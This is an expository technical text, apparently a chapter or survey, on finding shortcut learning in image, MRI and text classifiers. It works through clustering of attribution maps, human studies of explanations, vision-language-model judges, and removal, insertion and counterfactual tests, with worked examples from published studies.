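With a single coordinate, both scatters are numbers and R is their ratio. Suppose one cluster has maps at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and another has maps at −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8. The centres are 1 and −1 and the overall mean is 0, so S_b = 1² + 1² = 2. Four maps lie 0.2 from their cluster's centre, so S_w = 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 and R = 2 / 0.16 = 12.5. If those four maps lay 0.8 from their cluster's centre, S_w would be 2.56 and R would drop to about 0.8.

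S_b counts each cluster once, regardless of its size, which helps with rare shortcuts. If 50 maps lie at 0 and 50 at 1, S_b is 0.5. If 98 lie at 0 and 2 at 1, the overall mean moves to 0.02 and S_b rises to 0.96.

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the data, in each of which one digit had a distinctive colour in 20% of its images, and trained a network on each version. They then added the colour to every validation image. A network that relied on the colour would classify every image as that digit, so its accuracy would drop sharply. Six versions had a high τ, and in five of these the accuracy fell below 30%. In the sixth, where the coloured digit was 1, the colour reduced accuracy comparatively little. The network trained with coloured eights often misclassified other coloured digits as eights, but its τ was close to zero, so the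 score missed this shortcut.

On ImageNet, the researchers examined by hand the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and recorded which contained a likely shortcut. Among the top 20, the ranking by τ agreed well with these records. In the other two sets it was close to random, because likely shortcuts appeared only sporadically. A class with a low τ can therefore still contain a shortcut. The records were the researchers' own subjective judgements, as they point out, and 20 classes is a small sample for testing a ranking.

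Within a class, the analyst can recompute τ with one cluster left out at a time and start with the cluster whose removal lowers τ most. The class "laptop" stood out in the ranking because it contains many near-copies of one picture. Besides the watermarks, mannequin heads and grey borders, the search found rounded corners on a few pictures of stoles, a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas (small wind instruments) and the outlines of puzzle pieces in "jigsaw puzzle". The Latin-letter watermark from "carton" also appeared in many other classes.

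A high τ only indicates a possible shortcut. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained ordinary, similar-looking pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of men's upper bodies came third out of 32. Photographs of cars from the side could form just as tight a cluster as photographs with a watermark, because the formula doesn't account for what the class means. The analyst has to judge whether a cluster relies on the object or on a shortcut, and five questions help.

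### What do the highlighted regions share?

The analyst compares a cluster's images and maps with images of the same class from outside the cluster. For the garbage trucks, the difference is a watermark in the bottom left corner. A description of the difference is more useful if it is precise enough for a test to refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes up an earlier criticism that heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions without producing a testable claim. For example, "the network scores the image lower without the watermark" is much easier to test than "the network uses the corner."

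Attribution maps may not show which property of a highlighted area matters, even when they agree on the area. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for pointy noses with one for big noses. Three attribution methods highlighted the same area for both, although changes to a face that raise one classifier's score tend to lower the other's.

A shortcut may also have no fixed location in the image. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) examines a hair-colour classifier trained on photographs of celebrities, in which hair colour correlates with gender. The heatmaps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which a reader could easily mistake for a sensible strategy. The paper instead uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Varying one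 of these numbers changed the apparent gender of the rebuilt faces, and the same number correlated strongly with hair colour. Heatmaps did give a useful hint for photographs of lemons sorted by quality, where the shortcut had a fixed location.

It is also hard to tell which feature a classifier relies on when two features always occur together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A unit that responds to "doctor" and a unit that responds to "male" would then behave identically on all the data. Similarly, if every horse picture with a hurdle also has a rider in a helmet, inspecting the cluster cannot show which of these the classifier needs. The analyst must find or make images that contain one without the other.

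### Do the regions lie on the object?

If someone has outlined the object in each image, this question has a numerical answer. With M as the set of pixels inside the outline (the object mask), the share of relevance on the object is

share = Σ_(p in M) |R_p| / Σ_p |R_p|.

If the shortcut's location is known, the mask can cover the shortcut instead. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn et al., 2026) subtracts the average share of relevance inside this mask from 1. If a tag receives 30% of the relevance in one image and 10% in another, the average is 20% and the measure is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The paper treats the remainder as relevance on the core features, which is correct only if the classifier also ignores the rest of the background.

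These shares can mislead because they ignore area. An object that fills 80% of the picture would receive 80% of the relevance even if the map were uniform. A tag that covers 1% of the picture and receives 20% of the relevance has twenty times its share by area, but the object can still receive up to 80%, which looks reassuring. The shares also use absolute values, so they include evidence against the class. The Fisher vector classifier that recognised boats by water treated the boats themselves as evidence against the class, and this formula would count that negative relevance towards the object's share. Lapuschkin's group avoided both problems in the PASCAL VOC study by comparing positive relevance per pixel inside and outside the bounding box, though a box also includes some background.

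A high share does not rule out a shortcut inside the outline. In the laptop cluster, for example, a classifier could recognise the one repeated product image and learn very little about laptops.

### Is the feature part of what makes the label true?

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task, and a strong correlation with the label does not make it core. If every picture of a carton had the same watermark and no other picture did, the watermark would correlate perfectly with the label and still be spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises an earlier definition that excludes such cases by requiring a spurious feature to be non-predictive.

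A simple check is to imagine the picture without the feature and ask whether the label would still be correct. The label "horse" would still be correct without the source tag or the rider, so by this check both are shortcuts.

The puzzle-piece outlines in "jigsaw puzzle" are harder to judge. Anders and colleagues treat them as an artifact, but also note that in many of the pictures they are the only feature that defines the class. Without outlines, a finished puzzle looks like any other picture. When they trained the network to ignore the outlines, relevance in one example moved to the head of the panda shown on the puzzle, which has even less to do with being a puzzle. The disagreement over whether the outlines are an artifact comes partly from describing the feature too broadly. Cut lines between pieces are part of what makes something a jigsaw puzzle, but one supplier's template that repeats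 the same few outlines in the same places is not.

### Does the feature come from the way the data were collected?

Many shortcuts come from the source of the images, such as a website, camera, scanner or hospital. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. An analyst who has records of each image's source can compare the sources in a cluster with those in the rest of its class. If one hospital supplied 30% of a class's images but 90% of a cluster's, the analyst has reason to suspect a shortcut, even if nobody can see what the cluster's maps have in common.

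Comparing origin records can wrongly flag a cluster as a shortcut. For example, one hospital might photograph knees from the side while the others photograph them from the front, and the cluster would then reflect a legitimate view of the joint. The comparison can also miss shortcuts based on correlations that hold outside the dataset. Waterbirds live near water, so the origin records of their images may show nothing unusual.

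Some faults in data collection create shortcuts that look like medical findings. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of hundreds of models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The models had often used age as a shortcut, which inflated their reported accuracy. Signs of age are in the patient's body, where a doctor would expect a diagnostic model to look.

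### Will the link hold where the classifier is used?

A shortcut does the most damage when its link to the label changes after training. Koebler and colleagues test this with photographs of skin lesions, some of which show coloured bandages. Their training set has 1,800 benign and 1,800 malignant lesions. Half of the benign images contain a bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones do, so 900 of the 910 images with a bandage, or about 99%, are benign. In the test set, bandages are equally common in both classes, so they don't help predict the label. A classifier that had learned the training link would put patients with a malignant tumour and a bandage at particular risk.

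The answer depends on a forecast about future images, and that forecast may be wrong. A shortcut can do harm even when the link is stable. If birds keep to their usual backgrounds, the background rule will stay 98% accurate but still misclassify the birds in both minority groups. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those errors do and to whom.

### Riders, ships, follicles and stains

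People may disagree about a cluster because they disagree about facts, such as which feature the classifier uses or how often that feature will occur with the label in future. Experiments and new data can settle such disagreements. If people disagree about what the label should mean, the person who defines the task has to decide.

In the horse pictures with riders and hurdles, it is a question of fact whether the Fisher vector classifier responds to the hurdle or to something else, but whether the hurdle is a shortcut depends on the task. Both rider and hurdle are shortcuts if the task is to find horses in general, but core features if it is to find show-jumping scenes. Researchers don't always agree on which features are core. Anders and colleagues count the rider of a mountain bike among the "desired features" of the class, although a mountain bike without a rider is still a mountain bike.

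Whether water is a reliable cue for ships depends on where the classifier is used, because it also has to reject images without ships. Nearly all ships float, so water separates ships from cars and cats in a mixed photo collection. On a harbour camera, every picture contains water whether or not a ship is present, so water doesn't help detect them. Whether a shipwreck on land still counts as a boat is a separate question, which depends on how the label is defined.

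A shortcut can lie entirely inside the object, as size can for ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells mature. Pathologists determine a follicle's early stages mainly from the shape and number of layers of the cells around the egg, but follicles also grow as they mature, so size predicts the stage. A classifier that relied on size could have all its relevance on the follicle and pass any test based on a mask. To detect this, an analyst would have to compare follicles of equal size at different stages. But if the clinic's definition of a stage included a diameter, size would be a core feature.

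A mask doesn't help with the pink and purple casts on the tissue slides either, but the origin records do, because the cast varies by hospital. Colour can also be legitimate evidence. Laboratories stain tissue to make its structures visible, so the contrast between a cell's nucleus and its surroundings can be diagnostic even though the slide's overall tint is not.

A feature can also be legitimate for one class and spurious for another within the same classifier. ImageNet networks use tennis balls to recognise dogs, but tennis balls are the core feature of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class. Deleting them from the network's representation altogether would correct the dog class but damage the tennis ball class. Legitimacy also depends on the task. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, Chinese characters are a shortcut for identifying objects but useful evidence of where a photograph was taken.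 A feature therefore has to be judged for a particular class and task.

### Whether people notice unknown shortcuts

All five questions assume that the analyst notices the feature. Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption with networks whose faults they had created. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them to the affected class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

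The researchers first compared the explanations by computer. When an image contained the tag, the maps of the faulty networks highlighted it, but so did the maps of networks that ignored the tag. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map with all relevance on the tag, where 1 means the two are identical. For hand X-rays, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one. For dog breeds, the sound network scored higher, with 0.76 against 0.71. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

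In the human study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers, rating from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw either only the predictions or one of three kinds of explanation. The first kind came from SmoothGrad, an attribution method. The second came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a named concept. TCAV represents the concept by a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space estimated from examples with and without the concept. The third kind listed the training images that most influenced a prediction.

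| Explanation | Sound classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had no warning, because none led them to clearly reject the faulty classifier. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores still rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, whereas those who saw only predictions rated both the same. But a rating of 3 indicates doubt, which would be little help to a hospital that needs a decision. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores gave a median rating on the negative side.

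*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, summarises the results of Adebayo and colleagues more mildly, saying that heatmaps help people detect spurious correlations only under some conditions and that concept-based explanations help more. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any type of explanation method on this task and argues that some methods may work even when the shortcut is unknown. This argument is about the methods, and a person may still overlook what a good explanation shows.

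The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) test whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. For one experiment, the researchers deliberately biased a classifier of huskies and wolves so that participants who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict it badly. During a training phase, participants saw images with the classifier's predictions, some with explanations and some without. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanation. A poor explanation map can therefore mislead people about how the classifier works.

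Adebayo and colleagues did not show their participants clustered maps. Clustering might help people notice a repeated tag, because it places fifty pictures with that tag side by side. But it would not correct maps that highlight a tag the network ignores, and it could even group those maps into a cluster that wrongly looks like convincing evidence of a shortcut.

### Vision-language models as judges

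Developers can ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, instead of relying on a person's attention. In Koebler and colleagues' method, LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment (LVLM-VA), an expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class, and the model applies the description to individual images.

The method starts by choosing the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the theory that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident predictions. In a set of knee X-rays with letters added at the edge, 56% of the images chosen this way contained the letters, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the least confident images. The method then computes an attribution map for each chosen image and keeps only the positive relevance. It divides the image into regions around concentrations of relevance by fitting a Gaussian mixture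 to the pixel positions, weighted by relevance. Unlike SpRAy, which groups whole images, this step groups pixels within each image.

A vision-language model called the "Critic" receives the image, the regions, an overlay of the two, the correct label and the expert's description. It identifies which parts of the image belong to the class, compares them with each region and explains whether the region is relevant. A second model, the "Judge", turns this explanation into a yes-or-no verdict for each region, guided by examples of human verdicts. The regions judged irrelevant form a mask, and further training penalises the classifier for being sensitive to pixels inside it.

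The quality of the verdicts depended heavily on the model. On the knee X-rays, Koebler and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI:

| Critic and Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Verdict accuracy here means the share of flagged regions that contained part of the shortcut. It does not count shortcuts the model failed to flag, so a score of 100% does not mean that GPT-5 found every letter. In a user study, 18 people with a data science background and some familiarity with medical images agreed with GPT-4o's choice of regions in 88% of cases.

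The gain also depended on how the image was divided. With a general segmentation model, which follows the outlines of visible objects, the verdicts were equally accurate but the gain fell from 16 to 11 points. That model often put the letters and the knee in the same region, so no verdict could separate them.

For the skin lesions, the Critic flagged nearly everything outside the lesion, including regions without a bandage. Koebler and colleagues see this as an advantage because it also removes shadows and reflections that nobody had described. It works because the description clearly identifies the lesion as the relevant part. For the knees, the Critic could not identify which part of the joint was relevant and flagged only the region with the letters.

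Kuhn and colleagues try to do without the expert's description. They study a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches and processes them together, and they cluster its activations instead of attribution maps. They average the last layer's outputs over all patches of each image, reduce the result to 50 numbers and divide the images into two clusters with k-means. From the 20 images nearest each cluster's centre, they select the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster. A vision-language model describes these patches, and a language model condenses the descriptions into a sentence about a possible shortcut.

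A fixed rule can then choose the suspicious cluster without human help. For each cluster c it computes

score(c) = h + e^(−b_d) + (1 − e^(−b_n)).

The homogeneity h is high when most images in the cluster belong to one class. The other two terms, b_d and b_n, are Brier scores for the images of that dominant class and for the remaining images. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome (0 or 1). A shortcut should produce confident correct predictions on the dominant class and confident errors on the remaining images, so b_d should be low and b_n high. A cluster with h = 0.9, b_d = 0.01 and b_n = 0.8 gets a total of about 2.44, while one with h = 0.3 and both Brier scores at 0.1 gets 1.30, so the rule selects the first.

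A cluster of easy, typical images would also have a high h and a low b_d. Only b_n is specific to shortcuts, and it depends on the exceptions. In the skin-lesion data, 10 of 2,000 malignant training images had bandages. The method analyses a validation set a tenth of that size with similar proportions, which would contain about one such image. The rule also always selects the highest-scoring cluster, even if the classifier has no shortcut.

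It still worked well on three datasets with known shortcuts. After choosing a cluster, the method deletes patches that resemble the cluster's typical patches and retrains the network's last layer.

| Dataset and shortcut | Clustering accuracy | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, coloured bandages | 76.0% | 51.7% | 74.7% |
| Knee X-rays, letters at the edge | 100% | 37.3% | 81.7% |
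| Cartons and storage chests, Chinese characters | 91.6% | 69.0% | 87.0% |

Average group accuracy also rose in all three, and each run took about two minutes or less on a laptop. The results were more mixed on photographs of celebrities, where the method found shirt collars, jewellery and neckties instead of the expected gender cue. Kuhn and colleagues confirmed that several of these were spurious correlations, but they also found that removing one shortcut from the celebrity classifier led the network to rely on another.

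They tested the written descriptions on 50 people, who picked the most likely shortcut from three suggestions without seeing any images. Participants were right 91.2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time, because several suggestions were often correct. The task was much easier than the one used by Adebayo and colleagues, although the result seems far better. The method had already selected the suspicious cluster, and the researchers had checked that the three suggestions always included a correct one. Participants therefore only had to recognise a shortcut in a sentence, without having to discover it themselves as participants in the earlier study did.

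The language models were worse at telling shortcuts from relevant features. They were prompted to list possible shortcuts, but the prompt did not name the classes or the task. Given descriptions from the cluster without the letters, one model listed a repeated pattern of bones as a possible shortcut, although doctors examine the bones in a knee X-ray. For the celebrity photographs, a model listed blond hair as a possible shortcut for telling men from women, although the usual task with these photographs is to identify hair colour. The expert descriptions in LVLM-VA supply the missing information, but Koebler and colleagues note that experts may struggle to describe what they have learned to see.

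Bandages, letters and written characters occupy their own parts of the image, so a judge can reject one region and keep another. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious features do not always occupy separate regions. If a slide had a pink tint, every region would contain both the tint and the cells, so the judge could only keep or reject them together.

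## Testing whether the classifier depends on the suspected feature

A cluster whose maps highlight a watermark suggests that the classifier would score those images differently without the watermark. The maps alone can't confirm this, since Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can highlight a tag the network doesn't use. To test it, the analyst has to change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same, and compare the predictions.

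*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) explains how to test whether a classifier that detects fake speech relies on a suspected artifact. If an edit changes the artifact but leaves the legitimate evidence intact, a drop in performance shows that the classifier relies on the artifact. If the edit also hides legitimate evidence, that loss could explain the drop instead. Changing only the parts of a recording without speech avoids this ambiguity, but altering the recording's frequencies may also remove real signs that the speech is fake.

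### Removing the feature

The analyst can delete the feature from images that have it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on horse pictures. If the classifier's score for the class falls and the edit did not otherwise damage the image, the classifier was using the feature.

An unchanged prediction is weaker evidence than a changed one. Anders and colleagues note that natural shortcuts almost always appear alongside legitimate signs of the class, so they influence the prediction less than a planted backdoor trigger, which overrides those signs. A classifier that relies on the tag may therefore still predict "horse" without it, because the horse is still in the image.

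The analyst should measure the change in the score as well as count changed predictions, because one shortcut can hide the classifier's dependence on another. Alavi (2026) shows this with a simple linear model in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Suppose the core feature contributes 3 to the score of the correct class and two shortcuts contribute 2 each, for a total of 7. Reversing either shortcut alone changes its contribution from 2 to −2. The score drops to 3 but stays positive, so the prediction doesn't change, and a test that counts only changed predictions finds nothing. Reversing both lowers the score to −1, and the prediction becomes wrong. Alavi reports that the same thing happened with deep networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts.

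An analyst without a specific suspicion can test every part of the image in turn. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, did this with small greyscale pictures of clothes that had a 4 by 4 pixel square added in a fixed place for each class. They divided a picture of a sneaker into 49 squares and replaced each one with the matching square from each of 50 pictures of shirts. They measured the network's certainty by averaging 100 predictions, each made with some of its units randomly switched off. Certainty dropped sharply when they replaced the added square, and much less when they replaced the others. Some replacements of the added square had little effect because the shirt had bright pixels there, so testing with only one shirt could have missed the shortcut.

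### Inserting the feature

The opposite test adds the feature to images of other classes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network on pictures in which a patch appeared only on dogs, then pasted the patch onto test pictures of ships. The more dog pictures had carried the patch in training, the more often the network misclassified the patched ships. It also misclassified more of the dogs without a patch, so it had partly learned to rely on the patch instead of the dog.

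If inserting the feature raises the score of the suspected class, the feature influences the prediction even without the object it usually accompanies. If the score doesn't change, the classifier may ignore the feature or use it only with something else, such as a tag on a green background. The analyst may also have pasted the feature in the wrong place or at the wrong size.

Anders and colleagues summarise the effect in a sensitivity measure:

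S = (1/n) Σ_x ||f(h(x)) − f(x)||.

The sum runs over n images without the feature, f is the classifier's output, and h is a function that adds the feature. If f gives a single score, the double bars mean the absolute value of the change. If it gives several, they mean the length of the list of changes, treated as a vector. For an artifact in an image, h works pixel by pixel:

h(x) = a · x + (1 − a) · z,

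where z contains the artifact's pixel values, and a is 0 where the artifact covers the picture completely and 1 where it doesn't cover it at all.

For example, a classifier could give the following probabilities of "horse" to three pictures, each tested unchanged, with a source tag added, and with a plain grey patch the same size as the tag added instead.

| Picture | Unchanged | With tag | With grey patch |
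|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Boat | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tag changes the probabilities by 0.80, 0.60 and 0.05, so S = 1.45 / 3 = 0.48. For the grey patch, S = 0.09 / 3 = 0.03. The tag's value is hard to interpret alone, but comparing it with the patch's value shows that the classifier responds to the tag itself and not just to a covered corner. The average obscures how little the probability changed for the boat. S also ignores the direction of the change, so a feature that raised half of the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3 would have an S of 0.3 despite favouring neither class overall.

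The matching measure for removal, S_b, averages over the images that have the feature and uses a function that deletes it. Anders and colleagues note that adding a feature is usually easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath, and removing it requires guessing what was there.

### Comparing groups within a class

With shortcut labels, the analyst can also compare accuracy on existing images, for example on waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. The comparison has to stay within one class because most pictures with water show waterbirds. A network that recognised waterbirds better than landbirds would therefore be more accurate on pictures with water, even if it ignored the background.

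A gap within the class shows that the classifier makes more errors when the feature and class don't appear in their usual combination. It doesn't prove that the feature causes those errors, since waterbirds on land might also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden by grass. If there is no gap, the shortcut does no visible harm in these data, although minority groups are often too small to rule it out.

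The analyst can combine this comparison with an edit to the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masks the regions that contribute most to a shortcut and checks whether the gap between groups shrinks. It also records overall accuracy, because a mask that hides the object too could shrink the gap by making the classifier worse for every group.

### When the edit misleads

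An edit can change a prediction simply because the edited image looks unlike anything in the training data, as might happen when a grey box covers a watermark. The random noise in the borders of the aeroplane pictures probably had this effect, since it lowered the score more than cropping did. Hagos and colleagues used squares from real pictures to avoid artificial fillings, but a piece of shirt in a picture of a sneaker is still unusual.

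A placebo edit helps to separate these effects. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used one AI image editor on 500 images, both to remove an object and, as a control, to reproduce the image without removing anything. In one setting, the control shifted the tested model's answer probabilities by 0.035 on average. Removing the object shifted them by 0.061 more, so the editor's traces accounted for only about a third of the total effect. The placebo should resemble the real edit as closely as possible. For example, Alavi recommends replacing a background with another of the same type, because any large edit can move an extreme score.

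Edits can also damage the core feature. If an editor removes the water behind a duck and reshapes its feet, a lower "waterbird" score may be correct. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, uses an automatic validator to reject such edits, then checks a random sample of the accepted ones and discards any type of edit with too many errors. Even a modest error rate matters. If 12% of accepted edits change the prediction and 10% damaged the object, then in the worst case all the damaged images are among those whose prediction changed. Only 2 of every 90 valid edits, or about 2%, would then have changed the prediction.

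### Counterfactuals as evidence

An analyst who removes or inserts a feature must first guess which one to edit. In a counterfactual search, an algorithm instead looks for a small change to the input that flips the prediction, and the analyst examines what changed. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls a counterfactual true if it alters a causal feature and false if it alters a confounding one. A false counterfactual thus reveals a shortcut, even if nobody suspected it.

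Delzer and Bender, for example, trained a smile classifier on faces with watermarks. If making only the watermark bolder on an unsmiling face flips the prediction to "smiling", the classifier used the watermark. If a counterfactual flips the prediction by changing only the mouth, the classifier uses the mouth, but changing only the watermark might have flipped it too. The analyst therefore needs several different counterfactuals for the same image before concluding that the watermark has no effect.

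A counterfactual should change the image as little as possible, because a different prediction for a completely different face would not show what caused the change. It should also change one feature at a time. If the mouth and the watermark changed together, we couldn't tell which one affected the prediction. Changing only one can be difficult for an image generator trained on the same biased data, because smiles and bold watermarks usually occur together there. The result must also look like a real image, or the classifier may be reacting to a flaw in the picture.

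Adversarial noise fails this last requirement. It consists of tiny pixel changes that are calculated to flip the prediction and that a person can hardly see. Anders and colleagues point out that such noise is made for one image and has no effect on others, whereas a classifier learns a shortcut from many images and applies it to all of them. The noise does contain information about the classes. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks trained only on adversarial images, labelled with the wrong classes that the noise produced, could still classify clean images correctly. But the noise doesn't show the analyst a feature, such as a watermark or a mouth, that could be judged core or spurious.

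### The outline of the brain in Alzheimer's scans

A shortcut can come from a processing step that affects every image, so no unaffected images remain for comparison. Skull-stripping, a common step of this kind, deletes the skull and other non-brain tissue from a brain scan, leaving a sharp edge between the brain and a black background. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, suspected that networks learn to recognise Alzheimer's from this edge.

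They used 990 MRI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the research database ADNI. No person had scans in both the training and test sets. The researchers prepared eight versions of the data, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each group of four, one version kept the original grey values and the other three were binarised at different brightness thresholds, which turned every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) black or white. Binarising removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shapes. At the lowest threshold, a brain-only scan shows little more than the brain's outline. Higher thresholds also show the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities) and the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

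For each version, they trained the same small network up to 30 times, using ten data splits and three sets of starting weights. They also tested the networks on scans from two Austrian studies. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Binarisation threshold | Whole head, ADNI | Brain only, ADNI | Whole head, Austria | Brain only, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
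| 13.75% | about 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than ten points. Binarising the stripped scans, which removes all grey-white contrast, then lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The researchers compared the networks with McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of two networks gets right. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons between binarised and ordinary stripped scans showed a significant difference. With about 300 test scans per comparison, the test could easily miss a small difference, but shape alone was clearly enough to achieve most of the accuracy.

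The LRP maps also suggested that the network trained on ordinary stripped scans relied on the brain's outline. Relevance lay mostly along the edge of the brain. The maps had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the network whose input showed little more than the outline, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the four whole-head networks.

To apply SpRAy to the scans, Tinauer and colleagues downsampled each relevance map to 2-millimetre voxels, clustered the maps and chose the number of clusters from the largest eigengap. They averaged the maps in each cluster into a three-dimensional heatmap for each strategy. They clustered patients and healthy people together, which differs from the original method. Of the three networks they compared most closely, only the one trained on whole heads at the highest threshold had clusters that matched the diagnosis. One of its clusters had relevance on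 the skull, where signs of Alzheimer's disease would not be expected. For the network trained on ordinary stripped scans, the healthy people it misdiagnosed formed two clusters, one with relevance in the temporal lobe and the other with more relevance around the ventricles.

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping induces shortcut learning. But they trained separate networks on each version of the data, so the accuracies show what information is enough for the task, not what the network trained on ordinary stripped scans uses. A more direct test would give that network the same brains with slightly altered outlines. It is also debatable whether the outline is a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. The researchers describe brain volume as a well-established marker that skull-stripping makes artificially prominent.

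The Austrian scans are stronger evidence of a problem, because the advantage of skull-stripping fell from 10.5 points to 0.6 on them. Tinauer and colleagues found that stripping had introduced a systematic difference in brain volume between the two collections, which would mislead a network that relied on volume. That difference can't be the full explanation, because two of the networks trained on binarised whole heads also fell to near chance on scans that didn't have it.

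### Candidate shortcuts in text classifiers

With text, a program can check whether an edit has removed a feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to search for shortcuts automatically and test whether a classifier depends on them. It finds candidate shortcuts with a language model, GPT-4o, rather than by clustering explanations. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text.

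After correcting the code and merging duplicates, the method tests which patterns are associated with a label. It repeats the test on held-out data and keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns. It then looks at examples that contain a pattern but where the label associated with it is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the removal test.

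For the removal test, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label is still the same. The effect is the average of

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where "label" is the one associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

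They tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two main datasets. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic.

| Patterns remaining | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| After correcting and merging | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
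| Passed the group comparison, both models | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by removal, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by removal, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

All ten MNLI patterns for RoBERTa passed the group comparison, but the removal test confirmed only six. In the strongest confirmed pattern, the two sentences shared more than two words, and removing this overlap lowered the predicted probability of "implies" by 15 points on average. Removing negations from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points.

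The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label, a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. This example supports their conclusion only weakly, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negations did. The test may have been too small to detect a real effect, since it had only 27 edited texts for this pattern, compared with 421 for negations.

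Errors in the edits could also inflate the results. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 5 no longer clearly had the original label. If a tenth of the edits changed the correct answer and each lowered the probability by 80 points, those edits alone would lower the average by 8 points. However, the researchers tested both models on the same edited texts, and for three patterns BERT's probabilities changed clearly while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points. Faulty edits alone would be unlikely to produce that difference.

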